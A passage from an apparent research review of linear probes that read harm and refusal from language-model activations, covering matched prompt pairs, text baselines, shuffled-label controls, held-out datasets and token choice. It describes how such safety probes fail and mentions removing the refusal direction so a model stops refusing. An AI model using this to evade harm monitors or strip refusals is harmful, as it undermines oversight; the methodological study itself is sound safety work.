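| Llama 3.1 8B (modified) | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (modified) | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 57 of 70 | 22.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 68 of 70 | 28.6% |
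| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 48 of 70 | 22.9% |

The probes scored nearly perfectly on the broad test, but their scores fell by 0.14 to 0.30 on the matched pairs. At the original thresholds, they flagged 66 to 70 of the 70 harmful requests, but also most of the harmless ones. At the same thresholds, they had flagged at most 3 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. XSTest mainly tests whether alarming words cause a probe to flag safe prompts, and a probe can evidently pass it but still flag legitimate work on a dangerous subject.

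A badly placed threshold explains only part of the failure. Schwarz reset the threshold using four-fifths of the pairs, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every pair had been tested. Schwarz kept both members of a pair on the same side of each split. The last column averages the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless requests flagged, so guessing would give 50%. Even the best models got 32 of the 140 requests wrong.

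Some of the false alarms at the original threshold may come from the length of the requests. Each Twin-70 request has 20 to 38 words, far more than a typical XSTest question, and taking the maximum over more tokens can only raise each component of the activation. That could move all the scores past a threshold set on shorter prompts. Length wouldn't explain the poor ranking within Twin-70, where the harmful and harmless requests had the same length limits.

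Schwarz also shuffled the harmless partners within each of ten subject categories. For Llama, the share of pairs in the right order fell from 82.9% to 71.2%, close to its pooled AUROC of 0.701. So a good part of Llama's success within pairs depended on comparing true partners. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the share fell only from 92.9% to 88.0%, which could be chance.

The other three cohorts showed the same pattern, with AUROC falling by 0.17 to 0.34. The "wall" in the title means that a probe ranks examples well on broad data but much worse on matched pairs, and that errors persist after its threshold is reset. Three of the five probes met all the criteria Schwarz had set in advance. The evidence for the two Qwen probes was mixed because their confidence intervals extended past one or more of the required margins.

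Other ways of fitting the probe changed the kind of error. Schwarz trained logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network on the same 200 broad prompts. At their own thresholds, these classifiers flagged no more than 15 of the 70 harmless requests, but they caught only 14 to 47 of the harmful ones. Logistic regression also ranked the requests somewhat better, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.89.

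Better training data may help more. On the three smaller models, Schwarz tried a difference-in-means direction adjusted for how activations normally vary, fitted to 3,008 hand-reviewed requests in 43 categories. It reached AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974 on Twin-70 and ordered every pair correctly, without training on any of the matched pairs. With a threshold taken from those 3,008 requests, it caught 66 to 68 harmful requests and flagged 11 to 18 harmless ones. Schwarz changed the data, the use of a chat template and the way of combining tokens at the same time, so the source of the improvement isn't clear. The result does show that the activations contain more of the distinction than the broad recipe extracts.

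Probes trained on the matched pairs themselves did best, with AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on pairs they hadn't seen. But a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.955 after the same kind of training, and adding activations to a text-based classifier gave no detectable improvement. The pairs evidently still contain wording that distinguishes the classes. An automated judge found that the two requests had the same topic in 92.9% of its readings but the same form in only 72.1%. Word cues learned from the broad data transferred poorly to Twin-70, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57, so they probably don't explain the performance that the activation probes retained.

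In all of these results, Schwarz sorted the requests by harm labels, not by whether the models refused them. Two of the five models were also community versions whose refusal behaviour had been modified after training. The study shows that a direction found with the usual recipe responds strongly to dangerous subject matter, but it can't show how well that direction tracks refusal.

### Crossing harm with sentence form

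Harmful and harmless prompts can also differ in grammar. An experiment described in an online forum post tested this by varying harm and sentence form independently in 20 sets of four sentences. Each set had a harmful and a harmless request, such as for instructions for creating ransomware or a screensaver, and a statement about each of the same two things. The experiment scored all 80 sentences in nine models, from an 82-million-parameter model to Llama-3.1-8B, along a direction meant to distinguish refusal from compliance.

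The post reports its results as partial eta squared, which measures the share of variation in a score that one factor accounts for after excluding the variation due to the other factors. The formula is SS_factor / (SS_factor + SS_error), where SS_factor is the sum of squared differences that the factor accounts for and SS_error is the sum that none of the factors explains. If sentence form accounted for 6 units and 4 remained unexplained, its value would be 0.6, however much harm contributed. The values for different factors therefore don't have to add up to 1.

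The value averaged 0.638 for sentence form and 0.083 for harm across the nine models. Form had a statistically significant effect in all nine models and harm in five. In 77% of the quadruplets, the harmless version scored higher than the harmful one. The post calls this effect inverted, but it associates high scores with compliance in one place and with triggering refusal in another, so the sign is hard to interpret. The size of the gap between form and harm doesn't depend on the sign.

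That gap is a reason to be careful about grammar, but it is weak evidence about ordinary refusal probes. The post hasn't been peer reviewed, and its direction came from 15 pairs of phrases used to refuse or agree, such as "I can't" and "Of course", rather than from the usual method. The phrases in these pairs also differ in style. The activations were averaged over all the tokens in a sentence, and grammar may affect that average more than it affects the activation at the final template token. A genuine refusal signal might well change with sentence form too, because a statement asks for nothing and so leaves nothing to refuse.

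The harm comparison isn't a matched topic pair either, because replacing ransomware with a screensaver changes the subject along with the harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) instead varied harm and alarming wording independently. It found that a Qwen model refused 59% of harmless but alarming prompts, even though a harm probe gave them an average score of 0.23, compared with 0.98 for harmful prompts. The practical lesson is to keep the sentence form the same within each pair and vary it across the set.

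### What matching can remove or add

Matching cancels whatever the two prompts share, including anything the model uses to decide whether to refuse. Kim and Kim's fine-tuned models had learned to refuse partly in response to words such as *kill*. If both prompts in a pair contain such a word, its contribution to refusal disappears from the difference between them. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) reports that in one 2-billion-parameter model, topic-matched prompts gave a much smaller difference than unmatched ones, too small to affect refusals, and attributes this to the topic component cancelling out. A weak result on matched pairs could mean either that the direction found with unmatched prompts consisted largely of topic or that topic was part of what caused the refusals.

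Smaller differences also take more data to measure. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so if the true difference is halved and the scatter stays the same, measuring it equally well takes four times as many pairs. If two prompts are so alike that the model refuses both or answers both, there is little or no refusal difference between them, and adding more such pairs doesn't help. These pairs can still be used to test whether a probe follows harm, but not to train one to detect refusal. It helps to build several sets, from loosely to closely matched, and to report the model's refusal rates and the probe's scores for each.

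Editing a harmful request to make it harmless can add a cue as well as remove one. The quickest edit is often to attach a reason, such as "for an authorised audit". If only the harmless prompts contain such phrases, a probe can learn to detect the phrases. Minimal edits can also produce odd requests. "How do I steal a car that I already own?" is harmless, but hardly anyone would write it, and the probe may respond to the oddness. The problem gets worse when one procedure rewrites a whole harmful dataset, since it may leave the same pattern in every rewritten prompt.

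Some pairs can be written by editing a harmless prompt into a harmful one, and others by doing the reverse, so that signs of editing don't line up with the labels. Phrases that justify the request can go in both prompts, because people making harmful requests also claim to be authorised. A reader who sees only one prompt from each pair can try to guess whether it was edited. If the guesses are better than chance, the probe may be able to use the same clues.

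## Checking for wording, dataset and chance effects

Careful pairing removes only the cues that the writer thought of. A probe can also do well because it detects which dataset a prompt came from, or because it has so many adjustable weights that it could fit any labels. Four checks test for these explanations, listed roughly in order of the effort they take.

1. **Train a word-count classifier on the raw text.** This needs no language model, and it shows how much of the probe's success the wording could explain.
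2. **Probe an untrained copy of the model.** The same prompts go through a network with random weights, which can't represent harm or refusal.
3. **Fit the same kind of probe to arbitrary or shuffled labels.** This takes many repeated fits, and some versions need extra prompts on unrelated subjects.
4. **Test on sources that the probe has never seen.** This needs new labelled prompts and, for a refusal probe, new responses from the model.

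Most of the published results below come from probes trained on harm labels. The checks work the same way on refusal labels.

### What the words alone can predict

A word-count classifier counts how often each vocabulary word appears in a prompt and learns a weight for each word. If it separates refused prompts from answered ones as well as the probe does, the test can't show that the probe uses anything beyond wording.

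*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compares probes with text classifiers on XSTest, using four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. XSTest suits this comparison because its safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. Tsatsos held out one type of safe prompt at a time, together with its unsafe counterparts, and trained on the rest. The text classifiers used single words, words plus word pairs, strings of three to five characters, or prompt length alone. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text classifier.

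Tsatsos then tested the XSTest-trained classifiers on 2,474 prompts from OR-Bench and Alpaca. The probes' margin over the text baseline ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, so in at least one model the probe barely improved on the baseline. The margin therefore has to be measured again on each new test set. The probes also flagged 29 to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not.

Even prompt length can help a probe tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes. The harmful requests averaged 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8, and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.654. A probe that scored 0.65 on those prompts would be well above chance, but the score would not be evidence that it detected anything more than length.

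A tie between the probe and the word counts doesn't prove that the probe is counting words, since two classifiers can reach the same answers in different ways. The probe could also win clearly by reading sentence form rather than refusal, because word counts largely ignore grammar and sentence form had a large effect on scores in the matched quadruplets described earlier. The prompts on which the two classifiers disagree are the most useful, because the model's actual response shows which one was right.

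### Harmless requests in a harmful form

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, applied several of these checks to probes for harmful requests. They used seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families and trained a support vector machine on the last token's activation at the last layer. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, accuracy was above 98% for every combination of model and data.

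They then trained naive Bayes classifiers, which estimate how likely each word or short phrase is to appear in harmful and in harmless prompts and combine the evidence. These classifiers reached 84 to 100% accuracy, mostly above 95%, without using a language model. The probes' accuracy on familiar data therefore gave little reason to think that they had detected anything beyond vocabulary.

For a more direct test, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They ran probes trained on the original harmful prompts and on ordinary instructions from Alpaca or a similar dataset, Dolly, on these rewrites. GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites so that they no longer had the form of the originals. The table gives the probes' accuracy when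 the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca.

| Model and harmful dataset | Original test | Harmless rewrites | Paraphrased rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
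| Qwen2.5 14B, HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

Across all four harmful datasets and both harmless ones, the probes correctly classified only 8 to 37% of the rewrites as harmless. They also misclassified 40 to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts as harmful. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned trigger words and "instructional patterns", meaning the typical phrasing of harmful datasets, instead of harmfulness.

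The paper is inconsistent about whether the rewrites are harmful. It first predicts that a probe that detected harmful meaning would do worse on them, which makes sense only if they still count as harmful. It later treats the low figures as false alarms on harmless text, which is the only reading that fits the paraphrase results.

The rewrites are good evidence that the probes relied on form. Every training prompt with that form was harmful, so training did not penalize the probes for using it. But the rewrites may exaggerate the effect, because some may be odd and some may share word fragments with the harmful prompts. GPT-4o had instructions to use words that look or sound like the originals, with "lauder clothes" as an example replacement for "launder money".

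The recovery after paraphrasing is harder to interpret, because the researchers paraphrased only harmless prompts. A probe that never flagged unfamiliar wording would score 100% on them. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would show whether the probe still flags them.

### What a collapse in accuracy can show

In Wang and colleagues' study, the probes' performance fell most on datasets they had not been trained on. Probes trained on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, flagged between 0 and 30.5% of HarmBench and between 0.4 and 43.4% of AdvBench.

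Each of these test sets contains only harmful prompts, so accuracy is the share that scores above the threshold. Suppose harmful training prompts score about 8 and harmless ones about 2, with the threshold at 5. If prompts from a new source all score 4 points lower, its harmful prompts score about 4 and its harmless ones about −2. The probe misses the harmful prompts but still ranks them all above the harmless ones, with an AUROC of 1, so lowering the threshold would fix the errors.

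The study reports no AUROC on new data, but the flag rates it reports limit what the AUROC could be. If a probe flags a share p of the harmful prompts and a share q of the harmless ones, every flagged prompt scores higher than every unflagged one. So when each harmful prompt is compared with each harmless one, at least p(1 − q) of the comparisons are right and at least q(1 − p) are wrong. One Qwen2.5 14B probe flagged 43.4% of AdvBench and 16.0% of Dolly's harmless prompts, so its AUROC on those two sets could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.91.

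A common shift in the scores can't be the whole explanation. For 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly. With ForbiddenQuestions as its harmful training set, the Llama 3.1 70B probe flagged 0.5% of HarmBench and 5.4% of Dolly. A uniform shift that preserved the ranking could not have given the harmful set the lower share. Sentence form is a plausible cause. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions, so the probe may have learned to flag questions, which are common in Dolly.

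The false-alarm rates on XSTest have the same weakness because they also depend on the threshold. Schwarz's broad probes, which also used Alpaca as the harmless training set, flagged at most about 1% of the same prompts, compared with 40 to 80% here. The two studies read the activations, fit the probe and set its threshold differently, so we can't tell from this contrast which direction was better. But the contrast does show that we can learn little from a false-alarm rate without knowing how many harmful prompts the same threshold catches.

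Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe. The models correctly classified between 96.5% and 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, so they could make the distinction that the probes had missed. A linear probe still might not find that distinction at the last token of an ordinary request, because asking the question may lead the model to compute something it otherwise wouldn't. But Schwarz's improved direction did far better on matched pairs than the broad probes, which suggests that a linear probe can recover much of the distinction.

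The researchers tried other layers and classifiers, but the results changed little. Probes on the first, middle and last layers detected 23 to 46% of AdvBench. On Gemma 3 4B, logistic regression and a small neural network matched the support vector machine on familiar data and did about as badly on the rewrites. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem is inherent to probing. But all these probes were trained on the same kind of data, in which harmful and harmless prompts also differed in form, and that alone could explain their similar failures. The results are therefore stronger evidence of a problem with the training data than of a problem with the activations.

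### Probing an untrained model

A model with random weights has learned nothing about harm, but its activations still depend on which tokens the prompt contains, so a linear probe can use them to classify prompts much as a word-count classifier would. A researcher can test for this by creating a randomly initialised copy of the model with the same architecture and tokenizer, collecting its activations for the same prompts, and fitting and testing the probe as before. The researcher then reports how much better the probe performs on the trained model than on the random copy.

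Researchers followed this effect through 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, saved between random initialisation and the finished chat model. At each checkpoint they computed difference-in-means directions for seven categories of harm, such as violence and financial crime. They used 1,000 harmful training prompts per category from BeaverTails and harmless prompts from Alpaca. On held-out prompts from the same two sources, AUROC was already very high near initialisation. The finished model's high scores on that test are therefore not evidence that it learned to represent harm.

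The researchers next had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. In some categories, the early scores fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum even at initialisation, so those rewritten prompts must still have contained a cue that was detectable in the untrained model. After chat training the scores were high again, which suggests that the finished model's directions depended less on exact wording.

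Early scores were close to chance only when the harmful and harmless prompts had the same structure. The researchers tested this using Wang and colleagues' AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with their harmless rewrites. The randomly initialised model scored near 0.5, and scores rose fairly steadily during training. When the paraphrased versions replaced the rewrites, high scores reappeared early in training. Only the harmless prompts had been paraphrased, which gave the two classes different sentence structures and restored a cue that the first rewrites had removed.

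The rise during training is evidence that the trained activations contain something that the random ones lack. It is less clear what that is, because each harmful prompt still differs from its rewrite in the words that GPT-4o replaced. The model may have learned only to group *bomb* with other dangerous words, and a direction that responds to such words could produce the same rise even if the model does not evaluate the request as a whole.

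### Control tasks and null probes

The idea of testing a probe on meaningless labels comes from research on grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were concerned that a probe trained to identify parts of speech might memorise which words are verbs. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so *walk* might always be labelled "adjective". Because the labels are random, a probe can do well on this task only by memorising the label for each word.

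They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe that correctly predicts 97% of real labels and 92% of random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points. In their experiments, activations from one layer of ELMo, an early language model, gave about the same part-of-speech tagging accuracy as random representations but much higher selectivity.

Later work questioned what the control score measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no trained weights solves the control task for every word in the training set. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that the control score dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. The score therefore depends on both how easily the activations reveal each word and how much the probe can memorise,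 and selectivity can't separate these two effects.

A refusal probe reads whole prompts, which rarely repeat, so random labels must be assigned by a feature that prompts share, and topic is the natural choice. A researcher could label all drug and fraud prompts 1 and all weapons and hacking prompts 0, then train the usual probe on those labels. A high score on new prompts from those four topics would show that topic is easy to read from the activations, so a refusal probe could do well by using it.

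Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, ran a simpler version of this check while studying political censorship. The main probe separated 24 prompts about subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang, from 24 controls on other subjects. It was 100% accurate on its training prompts at every layer tested in all nine open models. Null probes trained in Qwen3-8B to distinguish food from technology, science from history, or geography from music were also 100% accurate on their training prompts, so this score alone doesn't show that a model has a special mechanism for detecting a sensitive subject.

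Frank also shuffled the political labels at random 200 times, and from the third layer onwards the probe still fitted its training prompts perfectly. This happens because a linear probe on Qwen3-8B has 4,096 weights and a constant to adjust, while 48 prompts give only 48 equations of the form w·h + c = y. With so many more unknowns than equations, some choice of weights and constant will fit any labels, unless the activations lie in an unusually restricted arrangement. The usual recipe's 200 prompts are still far fewer than 4,096, so high training accuracy there doesn't show that the probe has found a real pattern either.

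On held-out prompts, accuracy with shuffled labels fell to about 50%. With the real labels, Frank left out one of the six political topics at a time, and accuracy on the omitted topic was between 93.8% and 100% at each model's best layer. Choosing the layer after seeing the results inflates accuracy for some models. When accuracy was averaged over a band of middle and late layers fixed in advance, it fell from 94.8% to 78.8% for GLM-4-9B and from 99.0% to 83.3% for Phi-4-mini. Each omitted topic also had only two to eight test prompts.

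Frank takes a probe's success on new topics as evidence of a general concept of political sensitivity. But all six topics concern China, and the controls don't concern the Chinese government, so a probe that recognised China could do just as well. Leaving out one topic doesn't remove a cue that all the topics share. A refusal probe trained on drugs, weapons and hacking could pass the same test by responding to crime in general.

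The political probes certainly weren't measuring refusal. Qwen3-8B refused 4 of 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese, while Qwen3.5-4B refused none and instead answered in line with official Chinese narratives. Yet the probe read the topic about equally well in both models, scoring 97.9% on Qwen3-8B and 100% on Qwen3.5-4B.

Frank sorts the evidence for a probe into four levels:

1. **Separating the training prompts.** With few prompts and many dimensions, any labels will do.
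2. **Predicting held-out categories.** The probe has found something that the categories share.
3. **Changing behaviour by intervention.** Removing the probed direction changes the model's responses, so the direction affects what the model does.
4. **Examining how the model fails.** The errors after the intervention show what else the direction contained.

Qwen3-8B shows why the last level matters. After Frank removed the political direction, the model stopped refusing, but 39% of its responses described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. In that model, the direction evidently contained knowledge of the topic as well as whatever led to refusal.

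### Comparing a probe with chance

To use shuffling as a statistical test, the researcher repeats the whole procedure, including any choice of layer, with shuffled labels and records the held-out score each time. If the real score is higher than all 200 shuffled scores, a result that good would occur by chance about once in 201 times. A single shuffle isn't enough. The OLMo researchers shuffled their training labels 20 times and got an average AUROC of 0.512, but in the later checkpoints individual runs scored much higher or lower.

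This spread comes from small accidental imbalances. If a shuffle makes one group 51% harmful prompts and the other 49%, the difference between the group averages contains 2% of the true difference between harmful and harmless prompts. That is a short vector, but AUROC depends only on its direction. If the two kinds of prompts are far apart and otherwise vary little, even this short vector can rank them well, or backwards if the imbalance goes the other way.

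Ordinary shuffling breaks every link between the labels and the prompts, including topic, so a refusal probe that reads only topic will easily do better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. A stricter version shuffles refusal labels only among prompts on the same topic. If the model refuses 90% of weapons prompts and 10% of cooking prompts, the shuffle preserves those rates. A probe that reads only topic then does about as well on shuffled labels as on real ones, while a probe that follows the decision does better on the real ones. Zhang and colleagues used the same method for length, shuffling harm labels among prompts of similar length to check that length didn't explain a difference in refusal rates.

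Chance also affects the direction itself when the sample is small. Frank compared each model's political direction with a harm direction computed first from 8 pairs of prompts and then from 120. In Yi-1.5-9B, the cosine similarity between the two directions fell from 0.83 with 8 pairs to 0.06 with 120. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons.

### Data from unseen sources

Shuffling the labels can't reveal whether a probe is recognising datasets, because shuffling removes the correlation between labels and datasets. Detecting this requires testing on held-out sources, as recommended earlier. Two recent studies measured how much held-out sources change the results of probes for malicious prompts.

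Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, other attacks and ordinary text. On Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. The pooled AUROC fell to 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training and used for testing. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

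For most of the datasets, the probe could get the label right just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. After Fomin merged two that used the same system prompts, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the raw activations with 89% accuracy. The shortcut also affected datasets that contained both classes. In five of these, accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 percentage points when the dataset was left out of training. Reweighting the prompts and removing the directions that identified datasets did not close the gap.

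Part of the drop may instead come from kinds of attack missing from the training data, as may have happened with Zhao and colleagues' harm detector. Comparing the drop with the effect of leaving a whole category of attack out of training helps separate the two explanations.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) applied the same method to 29 datasets. Its best probe averaged 0.918 on unseen datasets, compared with 0.998 on familiar ones. The paper also gives direct evidence that scores can shift between datasets. A small neural network's AUROC averaged 0.844 when computed separately for each unseen dataset, but was only 0.747 when scores from all of them were pooled. The network ranked prompts fairly well within a dataset, but the same score could mean different things in different datasets, so no single threshold would have suited them all.

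Holding out whole sources isn't enough if versions of the same request appear in both the training and test sets. Zhang and colleagues withdrew one of their own results for this reason. They had fitted a harm direction to ordinary requests and tested it on disguised versions of the same requests, where it separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly in all four models. But where a model could interpret the disguised request, the two versions had similar activations, so the direction could give the right label by matching the request to its original.

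When the researchers kept the tested requests out of the training data, AUROC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811. A test with shuffled labels had not revealed this leak between training and test data. The same leak can occur with paraphrases, translations, jailbroken versions, and requests repeated under different system prompts, so all versions of a request have to go on the same side of the train-test split.

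## Choosing the token and layer to read

A probe trained on well-matched data can still read the wrong signal if it is applied at the wrong token or layer. In a model with 32 layers and five template tokens after the request, a researcher can fit a probe to any of 160 activations. Zhao and colleagues provide the main evidence that the choice matters. They applied one scoring method at two tokens in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and found that the scores followed harm at the final instruction token and refusal at the final template token.

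### The same score at two tokens

The model has processed the whole request by the time it reaches either token. Only the template lies between them. In Llama 2 this is a marker that closes the user's turn, and the other two models also have markers that open the assistant's turn. Removing these markers cut refusal rates on AdvBench from 96–100% to 58.9–85.3%. Zhao and colleagues took this as a hint that the models decide to refuse while processing the template.

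The hint is weak by itself because chat models are rarely trained on requests without the template, and an unfamiliar format could weaken refusals for other reasons. Phrase matching also counts any reply without a stock apology as acceptance. Llama 2 began by talking about magicians when asked, without the template, for a tutorial on manipulating or tricking people. It may have misunderstood the request rather than decided to help.

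The main experiment looks at the activations directly. At each token and layer, the researchers averaged the activations of refused harmful prompts to get one centre, μ_R, and those of complied harmless prompts to get another, μ_C. They then scored a new prompt with activation h by the difference between two cosine similarities:

s = cos(h, μ_R) − cos(h, μ_C)

If h has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the centre of the refused harmful prompts and 0.75 with the centre of the harmless prompts the model complied with, s is the difference, 0.07. A positive score means h is closer to the refused harmful centre. The mismatch groups show whether the score follows harm or refusal. If it follows harm, harmful prompts the model complied with should score positive and harmless prompts it refused should score negative. If it follows refusal, the signs should be reversed.

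| Group | Sign if the score follows harm | Sign if it follows refusal | Average at final instruction token | Average at final template token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied harmful | Positive | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| Refused harmless | Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive |

These results are consistent with the harm vector u being longer at the final instruction token and the refusal vector v being longer at the final template token.

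The layer matters too. At the final instruction token, the pattern held across the layers of all three models. At the final template token, Llama 3 and Qwen2 showed the refusal pattern from early layers on, but Llama 2 showed it only in later ones. A probe on an early layer of Llama 2 could therefore miss the decision even at the right token. Zhao and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 needs more layers to reach a decision because it is less capable, but they didn't test this.

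They also scored the two tokens before the final instruction token and every template token, averaging over layers 9 to 20. The final instruction token was the only one where the scores for both mismatch groups had the signs expected from a probe that reads harm in all three models, so moving the probe by one token can change what it reads.

### How many prompts the harm reading gets right

Those results are group averages, and a group can have a positive average even if many of its prompts have negative scores. The harm detector described at the start gives a better idea of how many do. It averages s over all layers at the final instruction token and flags a prompt if the result is above zero. The researchers built its two centres from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples.

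| Model | Complied harmful prompts it flagged | Refused harmless prompts it passed | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.9% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.3% | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.6% | 91.6% | 73.1% |

Guessing would average 50%, so the scores carry some information about harm in every model. Llama Guard 3 averages about 65%, 44% and 55% on the same prompts. But Llama 2 is the only model in which the detector comes close to the clean separation that the group averages suggest. The earlier method of bounding AUROC from flag rates puts the detector's AUROC on these two groups at 0.94 or higher for Llama 2, between 0.47 and 0.91 for Llama 3, and between 0.50 and 0.96 for Qwen2.

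The groups may also have been small. If the researchers truncated the percentages to one decimal place, 78.5% and 91.6% would match 11 of 14 and 11 of 12 prompts, or multiples of those counts. With 12 prompts, one more error would lower the 91.6% figure by about eight points.

The low figures for complied harmful prompts are hard to explain by a difference in datasets. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, and the researchers had already added refused SORRY-Bench prompts to the pool for the harmful centre because this improved classification. One possible cause is that harm isn't a single direction. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, while the corresponding refusal direction averaged 0.89. A centre that averages over several kinds of harm may be a poor match for any one of them.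 Llama 2's harmfulness directions were more alike across categories, which Zhao and colleagues suggest helps its detector generalise.

Llama 2's detector may also flag more text overall. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, it flagged 72.7% of the unsafe texts but also 64.7% of the safe ones. The Qwen2 and Llama 3 detectors flagged about a third of the unsafe texts and less than a fifth of the safe ones. A threshold of zero evidently isn't equivalent across the models, and the researchers say that zero may not be the best value. Some of the 93.9% could therefore come from a tendency to flag unfamiliar text. The refused harmless prompts wouldn't reveal this tendency, because they came from XSTest and the harmless centre drew on other XSTest prompts.

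### Whether both tokens had the same prompts

Zhao and colleagues looked for accepted harmful prompts separately for each token, so the datasets differed too. As discussed earlier, this difference may explain some of the contrast between tokens. The cleanest comparison would keep the prompts and their labels fixed and change only the token.

The labels may have changed too, because in testing the final instruction token the researchers could count a prompt as accepted even if the model accepted it only without the template. The activation at that token is the same whether or not template tokens follow it. An AdvBench prompt that the model accepts without the template and refuses with it could therefore count as accepted in this test and as refused in normal use. Its activation at the token would lie near the centre of the refused harmful prompts if the token carried either harm or an early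 sign of the refusal that the model normally gives. The more of these prompts the accepted group contained, the harder it is to tell from the group's position which signal the token carries.

The detector's test avoids this problem because its accepted prompts are ones the model accepted with its normal template. That makes the detector's results more reliable than the group averages, and for two of the three models they show a weaker harm reading. The refused harmless prompts don't have the problem either, since their labels also came from normal responses.

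The reading at the final template token has a different weakness. Harmful prompts that the model answered may lie near the answered harmless ones there because the model decided to answer, or because the SORRY-Bench requests that models answer are milder than those in AdvBench. The refused harmless prompts are more convincing, because they lie near the centre of the refused harmful prompts even though other XSTest prompts with the same kind of alarming wording helped to define the centre of the answered harmless ones. Directly comparing refused and answered XSTest prompts at that token would strengthen the argument further, because both groups would come from one source.

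Researchers could settle most of this with little work by repeating the experiment on one set of prompts. They would label each prompt by the model's response to the full template and read both tokens in the same pass through the model.

### The token that happens to end the request

The final template token is the same for every prompt, but the final instruction token may be a question mark, a full stop or a word. An activation contains information about its own token, so the output of a probe at the final instruction token can depend on punctuation.

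*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured this effect across 75 pretraining runs. It computed a harm direction at the last token of the instruction, then calculated how much of the variation in prompts' scores along that direction depended on which token ended the prompt. The ending token explained the scores in 71 of the runs. The paper concludes that its harm direction can't serve as a control that isolates refusal.

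The same effect could have helped produce the pattern at the final instruction token in Zhao and colleagues' study. All the XSTest prompts are questions, while the plain harmful requests printed as examples in the paper are instructions that end in a word or a full stop. Refused XSTest questions therefore end like the answered XSTest questions in the harmless centre, and accepted harmful prompts end like the refused harmful ones. Even if the activations at this token reflected only the ending, both mismatch groups would shift toward the pattern expected if the activations reflected harmfulness. We don't know how large this effect was, but it is easy to control.

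One control is to give every prompt the same ending, for example by rewriting them all as questions. Another is to subtract from each score the average for prompts with the same final token. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* used this correction to compare models trained on the same data. The models' harm scores still agreed after the correction, with an average correlation of 0.74 in the data recipes where agreement had been high. Something besides the final token was therefore consistent between models, but the correlation doesn't establish that it was harm.

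### Other model families and larger models

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed the two directions in newer models from 300 harmful AdvBench prompts and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. They used the same prompts at both tokens, so only the position differed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions were most alike around layer 12 and least alike in layers 20 to 28. In Qwen2.5 7B, their cosine similarity was only 0.05 to 0.17 through most of the network, with no comparable peak in the middle. A layer that separates the directions well in one model family may therefore not work as well in another.

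They also computed directions for Mistral 7B, Phi-3 14B and Gemma 2 9B. At the layer chosen for each model, the prompt directions were least similar in Llama and Gemma and most similar in Mistral and Qwen. The formula for choosing a layer favours low similarity, because one of the four terms it multiplies is 1 minus the absolute cosine similarity between these two directions. Similarity therefore tends to be lower at the chosen layer than at other layers.

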